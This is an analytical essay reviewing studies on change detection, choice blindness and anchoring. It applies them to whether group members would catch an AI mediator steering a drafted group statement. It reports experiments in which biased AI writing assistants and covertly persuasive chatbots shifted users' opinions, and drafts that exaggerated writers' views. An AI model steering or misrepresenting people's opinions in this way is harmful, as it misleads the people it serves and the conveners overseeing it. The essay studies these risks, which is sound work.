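Text-change experiments help here because they don't depend on what people knew beforehand. Participants read a short passage twice, sometimes with one word replaced the second time, and say whether anything has changed. Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004), in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, concluded that readers don't always work the full meaning of each word into their understanding of a sentence. How much detail they retain depends on focus, meaning whether the sentence singles the word out as the main point. "It was the bus fares that worried Ann" puts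 the fares in focus, whereas "Ann, who was worried about bus fares, voted yes" mentions them in passing. According to Sanford, Sanford and colleagues, in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, readers notice changes more readily when the word is in narrow focus, and they also seem to retain finer distinctions in its meaning.

A later experiment, reported in *Change detection*, seems at first to contradict this. Between the first sentence and the second, a noun such as "flower" could change to a broader term ("plant"), a narrower one ("rose") or an unrelated one ("prince"). People who read both sentences in the same language noticed nearly all the changes, whether or not the noun was in focus. Those who read the first in English and the second in French, their second language, noticed more of the changes when the noun was in focus or the new word was unrelated.

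This difference makes sense, because someone who reads the same sentence twice can spot a new word without thinking about its meaning. Across two languages every word is different, so a reader can detect a change only by comparing meanings. A member comparing a draft with her own opinion is closer to the bilingual readers, because the mediator has reworded everything. Having her opinion beside the draft should still help her, but less than if the mediator had edited her own sentences. The bilingual readers also had the disadvantage of reading in a second language, and their results varied with how good their French was, so the change of wording doesn't explain the whole gap. Some assembly members have the same disadvantage.

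### Warnings, payment and more time

The Moses experiments described here told participants that some questions would be faulty. Their results therefore show how much people miss even after a warning, which members of a deliberating group may never get. Researchers have tried several ways of improving on this:

| What the researchers changed | Errors missed without it | Errors missed with it | Reported by |
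|---|---|---|---|
| Put the wrong name first, in a true-or-false statement | 52% | 27% | Speckmann and Unkelbach |
| Printed the wrong word in capitals | 34% | 25% | Kamas and colleagues |
| Asked people only to look for errors, not to answer | 37% | 38% | Kamas and colleagues |
| Paid up to €12 for correct answers | 45% | 39% | Speckmann and Unkelbach |

"Missed" here means that people treated a faulty question as sound. The large improvement in the top row may not be due to focus alone, because Erickson and Mattson also changed the task from answering a question to judging a statement.

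People can catch more errors simply by becoming more willing to call anything an error, so Kamas and colleagues also counted how often participants flagged sound questions. Capitals made people slightly better at telling faulty questions from sound ones, but also more inclined to flag both. When participants only had to look for errors, they flagged 62% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones, compared with 40% and 5% when they had to answer the questions. Kamas and colleagues attribute this to greater readiness to flag rather than to sharper reading. The share of errors missed stayed the same because the people who had to answer could also say "don't know", and many did.

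More suspicion could still make sign-off more useful. Suppose half of all drafts are steered and a member flags steered and faithful drafts at these rates. If she approves every draft she doesn't flag, the chance that an approved draft is faithful rises from 61% to 70% when she only looks for errors. But she also objects to about twice as many faithful drafts, and the convener has to deal with those objections.

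Paying people for accuracy helped only a little. In two experiments with a total of 613 students, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some participants 30 cents for each right answer and deducted 30 cents for each wrong one. These participants fell for the illusion on 7.8 of 20 faulty questions, compared with 8.9 among participants without this incentive. But they correctly identified hardly any more of the faulty questions (9.1 against 8.8, a difference that could be due to chance). They fell for the illusion less often mainly because they chose "don't know" more often, which carried no penalty.

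Larger sums may make little difference. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised the stakes in other reasoning tasks to more than a month's income. People took 40% longer to respond but did only slightly better or no better. Speckmann's doctoral thesis (2022) reports further failed attempts to weaken such illusions and proposes combining motivation with lessons in how to avoid them. So assembly members may care a great deal about the outcome and still miss a changed word, although caring might make them more reluctant to approve a text they are unsure about.

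More time has a clearer effect. In their first two experiments, Beucler and colleagues asked people to answer each question within four or five seconds while memorising a pattern. People then saw the question again with no time limit. They caught 20% of the errors at first and 36% on the second look in one experiment, and 13% and 34% in the other. With no time limit, they answered more than 90% of the questions without errors correctly, so they generally knew the material. A second look is evidently worthwhile, but people still missed nearly two thirds of the errors.

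People who missed an error on their rushed first attempt were also less sure of their answers. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 72%, compared with 90% when they correctly answered a question without an error. They seem to have sensed something wrong with the word, although they were still fairly confident. A group member with a similar doubt might choose "agree" instead of "strongly agree", and nobody would recognise that as an objection.

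### An invented group statement

Suppose that a group has discussed a congestion charge, and that this invented statement reflects what its members wrote:

> Although a congestion charge would be hard on some drivers, it would make the buses faster. Some of us would accept it only if bus fares fell. The council should consider exempting people who work night shifts.

Suppose the draft the members see contains one of the following changes. The predictions are extrapolated from the experiments above, and nobody has tested them on this text.

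| Change | Effect on the meaning | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Some of us" becomes "a few of us" | The condition about fares looks marginal | Most members miss it. The two phrases are close in meaning, and the main point of the sentence is the fares. |
| "Should consider exempting" becomes "should exempt" | A suggestion becomes a demand | Most miss it, except perhaps someone who opposes exemptions. |
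| "Although a congestion charge would make the buses faster, it would be hard on some drivers" | The harm to drivers becomes the main point | Almost everyone misses it, because every claim is still there. |
| "People who work night shifts" becomes "people who own shops" | A different group gets the exemption | Most notice, because the two groups have little in common. |

The prediction about clause order is the most speculative, since none of these experiments tested it. But Kamas and colleagues cite work by Baker and Wagner in which people overlooked more errors in the part of a sentence that presented information as already given. An "although" clause is similar in that it concedes a point before the main one. Changing the order could therefore shift the emphasis and make members less likely to question whatever now follows "although".

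All the Moses questions contain a factual error, but steering a group statement doesn't require one. Someone who stops to think about the Ark can be certain that Moses is wrong, whereas each altered version of the congestion statement is something a group could sensibly say, so general knowledge wouldn't show that "a few of us" is wrong. The experiments probably overstate how often members would catch such changes, both for this reason and because participants knew they were looking for errors.

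In other respects, members have an advantage. The researchers picked substitutes that were likely to fool people, whereas a mediator that drops a condition by accident may make a more noticeable change. Members also know their own opinions better than most people know the story of the Ark. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite research in which expertise, or text that was harder to process, weakened the illusion. But even the member who insisted on lower fares can't tell whether "a few of us" is wrong unless she knows how many others set the same condition.

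## When altered answers are detected

A member can more easily spot changes to her own view, because she knows what she wrote. When researchers secretly alter people's own answers or choices, the share of changes people catch on the spot ranges from about 10% to 60%. The reasons for this range suggest which distortions of her view a member would catch in a draft.

### One survey, two detection rates

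*Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) reports much the same experiment, run twice before the 2016 American presidential election. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as "experienced" and "diplomatic", by marking a line with one candidate at each end. The researchers then moved some of the marks towards the middle. This weakened people's answers instead of reversing them, much as a draft might tone down what a member said.

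In New York, the experimenter stuck false marks over the real ones on a paper form and asked each of 69 people to explain about three of the altered answers. They corrected 12% of these. One man had put his mark for "experienced" 94% of the way towards Clinton. When he saw it at 59%, he explained that both candidates were experienced, Trump as a businessman. Online, 405 people reviewed their answers and corrected 41% of the altered ones.

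Strandberg and colleagues offer four possible explanations. The New Yorkers had little reason to doubt marks on paper, whereas people know that websites can malfunction. The New Yorkers also had to defend their answers aloud, which may have committed them to what they saw. They answered six weeks before the election, when fewer people may have made up their minds, while the online survey took place only days before it. The online survey also told participants to recheck their answers because question order can influence people, and this may have made them more alert.

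The two experiments can't separate these explanations, but other results make some of them less likely. Paper can't be the main obstacle, because people caught 41% of the reversals in the Lund group's paper moral survey and only 9% of Wu's swaps on a screen. Explaining an answer doesn't always discourage corrections either. In the 2018 Lund tablet experiments, people who had to give reasons corrected slightly more alterations than people who didn't. The instruction to check is therefore a strong candidate explanation, and people asked to sign off on a statement usually don't receive one.

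### Firm answers and large changes

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), trained magicians posed as political researchers in Buenos Aires a week before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off. They reversed some of the answers that 56 people had given on current issues, then asked them to explain the reversed answers. Participants detected 53 of the 131 reversals they had to explain (40%), and were more likely to detect a reversal when they had given the original answer firmly.

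In a much larger online version, about 2,400 people each saw two reversed answers and were asked whether they wanted to change them. They wanted to change 45% of the reversed answers and about 7% of the unaltered ones. If people also wanted to change 7% of the reversed answers when they noticed nothing wrong, they noticed something wrong with about 41% of them.

In this version, people caught roughly 25% of the reversals when their original answer had been close to neutral, and the rate rose by more than 40 percentage points for the firmest answers. But firmer answers were also changed more, so the higher rate may not be due to firmness itself. The software always put the false answer just past the middle, at 40 or 60 on a 100-point scale, which moved an answer of 95 by 55 points and an answer of 55 by only 15.

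Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, came closer to separating the effect of how firm an answer was from the effect of how far it was moved. They gave 118 people a political survey on a tablet and moved three of each person's answers to a random point on the other side of the scale. Participants corrected 58% of the altered answers. The researchers divided each move into the distance from the original answer to the midpoint, which measures how firm the answer was, and the distance beyond the midpoint. A typical difference in firmness mattered about three times as much as a typical difference in the distance beyond the midpoint, whose effect was uncertain. If only the size of the change mattered, the two distances should have had similar effects, since both add to it.

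McLaughlin and Somerville's *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013) suggests that people detect larger changes more often. They asked 98 people in Ireland to build imaginary pension portfolios of three to six funds, then replaced one of the funds before asking for an explanation. Participants detected 24.5% of the replacements when the new fund resembled the old one. When it was much riskier or much safer, those who remained detected 33.8%. The experiment ended for anyone who noticed a replacement, so participants who detected the similar fund never saw the larger change. If all of them would have detected that change too, its detection rate would have been 50%.

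In Grassi and colleagues' study of choices between pictures, people reported fewer swaps between similarly attractive faces, but similarity made no difference for colour photographs. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants caught 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones.

### Caring about the subject

There is surprisingly little evidence that people are harder to fool about things they care about. In the 2019 tablet study, Strandberg and colleagues asked participants how important each issue was to them and how confident they were in their views. They also measured political interest, involvement in a party or organisation, enjoyment of demanding thought and the wish to be consistent. None of these clearly predicted who would correct an alteration. With 118 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the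 estimates for confidence and political involvement were in the expected direction.

Earlier results on political involvement were mixed too. Politically involved people corrected more reversals in the Lund moral survey, but not in the 2018 experiments. In the United States, Clinton and Trump supporters both corrected an average of about 2.3 of the five online alterations. In Argentina, self-reported political engagement made no clear difference, but the issue did. Government supporters were especially good at catching reversals about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition supporters were especially good at catching those about corruption. A settled position on the particular issue may therefore help more than a general interest in politics.

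*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that resembled a public consultation. On a computer, 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16 chose between pairs of classroom chairs, blackboards and similar items. The researchers told about half of them that the headmaster would use their choices to improve the school. When the wrong chair appeared, 11% of these pupils objected in writing, compared with 10% of the others. Only nine of the 87 pupils objected, so the experiment had little chance of revealing an effect, but the prospect of real consequences clearly didn't make most pupils vigilant. Younger children choosing between toys caught about half the swaps. Nine- and ten-year-olds did better than seven- and eight-year-olds in one task but not in another. Researchers have generally found no effect of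 age among adults.

Grassi and colleagues told some participants that good choices would improve their chances of winning a €50 voucher, but these participants reported no more swaps than the rest. This was a weak test of incentives, because both groups already described themselves as highly motivated and the reward was for choosing well, not for spotting swaps.

What people know and how long they spend may matter more. In the pension experiment, the detection rate was about 4 percentage points higher for each extra minute spent building a portfolio, about 8 points higher for each extra correct answer in a short financial quiz, and about 6 points lower for each additional fund in the portfolio. These are correlations, and careful people may both take longer and notice more. People who already had a pension were, unexpectedly, 25 points less likely to notice, possibly because they found the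 exercise dull. A paragraph in the instructions warning that employers might secretly change workers' pension choices had no detectable effect.

### Memory and repetition

People may miss an alteration because they have forgotten their original answer. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested this with 88 people who rated the likeability of 20 faces on a ten-point scale. Moments later, participants saw each face again with their supposed rating and explained some of the ratings in writing. Three ratings per person had been changed by three points, and participants caught 40.5% of these changes.

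After some questionnaires, the researchers revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked people to recall the originals. People gave exactly the right number for 46% of the altered ratings, the same share as for unaltered ones. They were right for 43% of the alterations they had missed and 52% of those they had caught, a difference that could be due to chance. In about 67 cases, someone accepted a false rating but could still give the original a few minutes later.

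Some participants may have judged the face afresh and arrived at the same number. Even so, the information they needed was available, either in memory or by looking at the face again, and they didn't use it until someone told them there was a reason to. Similarly, a group member can remember that she insisted on lower bus fares and still approve a draft that omits them. On average, people's recollections did shift slightly towards the false ratings.

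People usually become more likely to detect alterations as they see more of them. In Sagana and colleagues' study, detection rose from 35% for the first altered rating to 47% for the third. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), an experiment with 32 people in Singapore, found that catching one swapped face made catching the next much more likely, but seeing more swaps without catching any did not help. Seven of the 12 people who caught a swap still missed a later one. After a first catch, people were better at noticing swaps of choices they had felt certain about.

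How often people detect the first swap is the best guide to sign-off, because a member may see only one steered draft. Only two of Taya and colleagues' 32 participants caught the first swap. In Grassi and colleagues' experiment with colour photographs, 24% of participants reported the first swap, although they reported 56% of all eight swaps.

The table counts alterations and people separately. The rates are for detection at the time, except that the pension figures include a few people who spoke up only afterwards.

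| Study | What changed | Alterations caught | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauerland and colleagues, adolescents | Chosen item became the other one | 10% | 10% (one swap each) |
| Strandberg and colleagues, New York | Mark moved towards the middle | 12% | 32% caught at least one |
| Taya and colleagues | Chosen face became the other one | 17% | 38% caught at least one of five |
| McLaughlin and Somerville | One fund became a similar fund | 24.5% | 24.5% (one swap each) |
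| McLaughlin and Somerville | One fund became a very different fund | 34% to 50% | 34% to 50% (one swap each) |
| Rieznik and colleagues, face to face | Answer reversed | 40% | 86% missed at least one |
| Sagana and colleagues | Rating moved three points out of ten | 40.5% | Not reported |
| Strandberg and colleagues, online | Mark moved towards the middle | 41% | 62% caught at least one of five |
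| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Answer moved just past the midpoint | 45% | About two thirds caught at least one of two |
| Grassi and colleagues, photographs | Chosen picture became the other one | 56% | 76% caught at least one of eight |
| Strandberg and colleagues, tablet | Answer reversed | 58% | 87% caught at least one of three |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces | Chosen face became the other one | 60% | 96% caught at least one of eight |

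Detection rates for swapped faces alone range from 17% to 60%, nearly the full range of the table. Grassi and colleagues made people look at the swapped face for five seconds before they could speak, and repeated the swap eight times. Procedural details like these probably account for much of the variation, so we can't infer a detection rate for group statements from the table.

### What people blame

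People can notice that something is wrong without knowing where the error came from. In Buenos Aires, everyone who detected a reversal treated it as their own mistake, and nobody suspected a trick. The New Yorkers who corrected a mark said they had made an error or changed their mind.

People blamed a wider range of causes when a computer was involved. Strandberg and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for correcting an answer on the tablet. In 37% of cases the person thought they had misread the question or the scale, in 34% they blamed the equipment, and in 29% they said they had changed their mind. People blamed themselves more often when the answer had moved a long way, so even large errors may not expose a faulty system.

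In a survey, it matters little what a person blames for an altered answer, since she corrects it either way. It could matter more in a deliberation. Suppose a draft drops a member's condition about bus fares, and she thinks she must have expressed it badly. She may write a critique explaining that, on reflection, fares should fall. The mediator can then restore the condition, but the record will suggest that she refined her opinion, and the convener won't learn that the draft had misreported it. If the same mediator makes the same error in 50 groups, the convener could mistake it for 50 people reconsidering their opinions.

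### Doubts that people keep to themselves

The pupil measurements by Grassi and colleagues pointed to covert detection, in which a person registers a change but doesn't report it. The researchers also tested for it by showing participants all the pairs of pictures after the experiment and asking which choices had been swapped. For the colour photographs, participants identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported and wrongly picked about 3% of the other pairs. For the faces, they identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported.

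Nine of the ten people who had reported no swapped photographs said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. Some of these memories may be reconstructions, since people who know that swaps occurred can work out that they would never have chosen a particular picture. But several participants mentioned earlier mismatches while the experiment was still running, which is harder to explain as reconstruction.

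Rieznik and colleagues found that people who left reversed answers unchanged tended to be less confident in them. Their online survey asked participants how confident they were in an answer before asking whether they wanted to change it. Among the 816 people who changed neither of their two reversed answers, 60% were less confident in those than in two unaltered answers. People tend to be less sure of moderate answers, and all the reversed answers were moderate, so the researchers also compared them with unaltered answers of similar strength. Average confidence was 74 out of 100 for the reversed answers people had accepted and 80 for the unaltered ones.

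Rieznik and colleagues attribute this lower confidence to unconscious detection. A simpler explanation may be that people find a position less convincing when it isn't theirs, without comparing it, even unconsciously, with what they said earlier. The distinction hardly matters for sign-off, because lower confidence would be a useful warning in either case.

The signal is weak. Suppose confidence ratings typically vary by 25 points from person to person and members rate independently. The average of five ratings then has a standard error of about 11 points, so a convener looking at one group could not reliably detect a six-point drop. With 100 groups of five for each of two mediators, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.6 points, and a six-point gap would be clear. Unvoiced doubt might therefore help someone audit a mediator over many sessions, provided the groups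 and topics were comparable, but it is unlikely to help correct a particular draft. Low confidence can also have innocent causes, such as a hard question or a compromise that nobody particularly likes.

Pupil size is also a weak sign that an answer has been altered. Grassi and colleagues used it to tell swapped pictures from genuine ones, and were right 65.5% of the time for photographs and 60.8% for faces. Always guessing the more common kind would have been right about 51% and 54% of the time, respectively. People mostly accept an offer to change an answer they strongly doubt, so the doubts that stay hidden are mostly mild. In the Argentine online survey, participants asked to change about 85% of the reversed answers in which they had very little confidence, compared with about 5% of those in which they had a great deal.

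### Which distortions a member would catch

Suppose a member wrote that she opposes a congestion charge unless bus fares fall. She is most likely to notice that the draft misstates her view if she holds that view firmly and the draft has her supporting the charge outright. It also helps if she knows the subject, if the statement makes only a few points, and if she has already found one error in it. Asking her to compare the draft with what she wrote would probably help too.

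She is less likely to notice a change if she was undecided about the fares, if the draft makes ten recommendations, or if it weakens her condition rather than dropping it. Telling her that the council will act on the statement may help less than one would expect. An opinion she considers important but holds loosely is probably easier to alter than a firm view on a minor point.

Subtle framing is a small alteration, and people usually detected small alterations least often. In the closest evidence, people in New York corrected 12% of weakened answers, and people in Argentina caught roughly 25% of reversals when their original answer had been near neutral. The Argentine figure falls to about 19% after allowing for the 7% of answers that people would have changed anyway. People in the American online survey caught 41% of weakened answers, so detection can be considerably higher, at least when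 people are asked to check.

Each of these alterations left a mark or number plainly in the wrong place. None of the experiments measured how often people notice a change of emphasis or strength in a text, such as moving a member's condition into an "although" clause or calling her requirement a concern.

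## Whether an AI draft pulls people towards it

A member who notices that a draft misstates her view may still correct it only partway, as mostly happened with the false answers in the film experiment by Stille and colleagues. Anchoring is the pull of a starting value or text on a later judgment. If AI drafts have this pull, a group that criticises and revises its statement will still end up close to the mediator's first draft.

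### Anchoring in numerical estimates

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel land on 10, and 45% among those who saw it land on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

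Researchers often measure the pull by dividing the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between the two anchors:

$$\frac{45-25}{65-10}\approx 0.36$$

A value of 0 would mean the wheel made no difference, and a value of 1 would mean the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move away from it, and stop at the near edge of the range they find plausible. The other main explanation is selective recall, which Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack developed in the 1990s. On their account, considering whether the anchor could be right brings to mind facts that fit it. After being asked whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below 20°C, people recognised summer words more quickly. Asking about 5°C had the same effect for winter words.

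The basic anchoring effect has replicated very well. The Many Labs project (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated four anchoring questions, such as one about the population of Chicago, with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and found large effects for all four. The evidence is less reliable when the anchor is an arbitrary number and people are deciding what to pay for something. In one experiment, people whose social security numbers ended in high digits offered more for wine and other goods, but later replications found much weaker effects.

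All this evidence concerns numbers, and it may not extend to texts. A reader can accept one sentence of a draft and reject the next. A draft also gives reasons, unlike a wheel of fortune, so someone who moves towards it may have learned something. If the explanations for anchoring also apply to texts, insufficient adjustment would lead a member to stop editing once the draft is acceptable to her, even if it doesn't say what she would have written. Through selective recall, a draft in favour of a congestion charge would remind her mainly of the charge's advantages.

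One experiment with an AI falls between the two cases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched on about 33% of trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and on 0.3% where it matched. Answering first therefore didn't remove the pull. But participants believed the AI had been trained for the task, so they had a sensible reason to defer to it, and they were only choosing between two words.

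### Editing a paragraph until it reflects one's opinion

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied a task much closer to sign-off. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political propositions. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the participant's rating, reasons or full paragraph. The instructions told participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

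Participants edited 23% of the paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor. When choosing a text to explain their opinion to someone, they preferred the AI's paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%, and had no preference in the rest. About half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

Many of the unedited paragraphs may have been fine, but in a third of cases the model had seen only a numerical rating, such as 80, and had to invent all the reasons. Participants were still willing to sign these paragraphs. They edited fewer than 30% of them and preferred more than half to their own.

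A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing that an AI was involved. The researchers left out the paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own. They also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes, on a scale where 50 meant ambivalent.

| How the AI paragraph seemed, compared with the writer's own | Difference on a 100-point scale | How acceptable writers found such a change |
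|---|---|---|
| More informative | 23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | 9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | 8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in political opinion | 4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers also saw the writers as more confident, by 7.8 points, when an AI had helped. Röttger and colleagues compared the readers' impressions with how the writers described themselves, and the impressions were less accurate with AI help. This counts against the explanation that people undersell their opinions in their own prose and the AI merely corrected this.

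A difference of 4.5 points would be hard to see in a single paragraph. It matters more when a convener uses the same model for many groups, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. A group statement may not become more extreme in the same way, since it has to satisfy people on different sides. But a model that makes individuals sound more certain than they are could well do the same to a group, which would be steering by strength even if nobody intended it.

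### Warnings and less distorting drafts

Röttger and colleagues next tested whether warnings helped. They had 669 new writers go through the same steps, and most had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing and again before choosing. Some messages said AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some said it makes writing clearer and more relevant, and some mentioned both. None of the messages reliably changed how often people edited or which text they preferred.

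Each message reached only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a change in preference of about six percentage points. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people accept these texts. I think that goes too far, because a writer who knows that AI drafts tend to exaggerate still doesn't know whether the draft she is reading does, or which sentence exaggerates.

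They then tried to improve the drafts themselves, in a study with 769 writers. Telling the model not to distort the writer's stance made little difference. The extra extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, which could be chance. A method called reranking worked better. The model wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and a second model, trained on readers' ratings from the first study, predicted the stance $s_k$ that readers would see in each candidate. Another predicted the stance $s^*$ they would have seen in the writer's own paragraph, judging by her list of reasons. On a scale where 50 is neutral, a candidate's excess extremity is

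$$\delta_k = |s_k-50|-|s^*-50|$$

The system scored each candidate by multiplying the size of this difference by 0.688 if the candidate was too extreme and by 0.448 if it was too moderate. These weights reflected how many writers had objected to each. The system then showed the writer the candidate with the lowest score. Suppose her own text would have come across as a 70, and three candidates come across as 82, 73 and 66. Their scores are 8.3, 2.1 and 1.8, so the system picks the third, although the second is slightly closer to her view.

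Reranking cut the extra extremity by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the AI's paragraph in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without reranking. Writers like drafts that make them seem clearer, more confident and more knowledgeable, and the less extreme drafts did less of this.

The formula measures only how extreme a text seems, so a draft could leave out a condition or swap one reason for another and still get a perfect score. Even so, the result is a problem for sign-off, because the more accurate drafts were less popular. The Habermas Machine picks candidate statements by their predicted approval, so it will tend to pass over the more accurate ones if accuracy and popularity conflict in group statements as they did here. The conflict may be weaker in a group, because members who disagree with an exaggeration will rate it lower.

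### Writing with a biased assistant

Röttger and colleagues' main experiment shows which texts people accept, but not whether a draft changes what they think. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) measured opinions directly in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote a short essay while an AI that the researchers had instructed to favour one side offered to complete their sentences.

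*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure. In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised tests in education while an AI suggested phrases of about 24 words, all favourable to testing, which they could insert by pressing the tab key. Afterwards, their opinions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those of people who had written alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing without help, and their opinions shifted less.

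About 30% of participants with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This group was self-selected, but people who turned down every argument for testing were presumably more opposed to it than average. That would tend to hide a shift rather than create one.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier. People who wrote with AI suggestions again moved towards the AI's side, while people who wrote alone did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand didn't reduce the shift, and neither did telling them immediately afterwards. Most hadn't noticed any bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

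Warnings also made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts* (2026), in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories after telling them it would try to persuade them. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson gave people some protection. Learning how an AI persuades people may be more useful than being told that it might be biased.

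Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not try to establish why opinions moved. One possibility is self-perception, in which people infer their views from what they have just written. Another is that the suggestions made one side's arguments easier to think of, which is very close to the selective-recall account of anchoring.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used a biased AI assistant to write about whether social media is good for society. They replayed each session so that the person could describe what they had been thinking. Suggestions appeared whenever someone paused for a couple of seconds, often before they had worked out what to say. People began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion rather than what they thought, and broad agreement was usually enough for them to accept it. One participant described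 the suggestions as "more like a default".

People's edits often left the AI's framing in place. One person wasn't sure that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, so they deleted "overall" from a sentence saying that it was, overall, good for society, but kept the rest. Two others argued against a suggestion they disliked, but they were still writing about the topic it had raised. Nearly everyone felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One said the AI hadn't influenced them because they had turned down some of its suggestions.

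Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant in that experiment were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. The median participant took only 28 words of a 112-word essay from the AI. But those with a critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with a favourable one wrote more about connecting with people around the world.

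People who saw more suggestions on a topic also wrote more about it. This alone is weak evidence that the suggestions influenced them, because the assistant was continuing what they had already typed, so someone who had started writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. The difference between the two assistants is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to one or the other.

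Members of a deliberating group are less likely than these writers to be pulled towards a draft if they write their opinions before seeing it, as they do with the Habermas Machine. The risk returns when they critique the draft, because they can reject anything in it but didn't choose which topics it raised. For example, if a draft on speed limits proposes educating drivers and leaves out deaths, members will probably argue about driver education.

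### Eight weeks of covert argument

The most recent evidence seems to contradict this. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

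| | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Williams-Ceci and colleagues' result is much closer to the second row than the first. They found a shift of almost half a point on a five-point scale, which would be a little under 0.4 standard deviations if the standard deviation of answers was about 1.2, which is a guess.

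The simplest explanation for the difference between the two results is how much attention people gave the topic. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may hardly ever mention economic policy, and the covert chatbot could not raise it first. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had everyone write an essay on the topic. The open conversation shows that people's views on the policy could move once they discussed it properly.

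Time may also explain part of the gap. The autocomplete experiments measured opinions shortly after people wrote, and such effects fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. The same experiments suggest that reading a finished text has a smaller effect than a conversation, with figures that imply a shift of about 7 points out of 100 for a written message and about 10 for a conversation.

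Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. That is reassuring for elections, but sign-off resembles the studies more than it resembles ordinary chatbot use. People in everyday life can ignore an AI or change the subject, whereas a convener brings members together to discuss one question and puts a draft about it in front of them.

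A steered statement can also succeed without changing anybody's mind, because it only needs members' approval. Röttger and colleagues found that people readily approve texts that make them sound different from how they describe themselves. Velez and colleagues' result is reassuring about members' private opinions, but it provides little evidence about what they will sign.

### Anchoring or better writing

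People may accept an AI draft because it pulls their judgment towards it, or because it is better written than what they would write themselves. The second explanation fits much of this evidence. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' main study had finished their own paragraph before they saw the AI's. If people always anchored on the first text, these writers would have stuck with their own, but most did not. They also liked the AI's drafts less when reranking had made them less clear. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees called the AI's prose "very superior writing", whichever side it took. Another started accepting suggestions without reading them to the end, because they sounded as if they were written by someone who knew the subject.

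Better writing might explain one result that Röttger and colleagues attribute to distortion. In two further studies, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more than unassisted ones and found their paragraphs more persuasive. These effects appeared mostly where the AI had greatly changed readers' impressions. But the researchers' measure of distortion included gains in clarity and information, which were largest where the person's own paragraph was weak, so the comparison may partly be between good and poor prose.

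Writing quality can't explain a difference in direction. The favourable and critical assistants in Jakesch's experiment ran on the same language model, so their prose was presumably about equally good, but the essays still diverged. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending after talking to a chatbot. Those whose chatbot framed the question in terms of particular values made different choices from those with a neutral one, although the researchers controlled the content.

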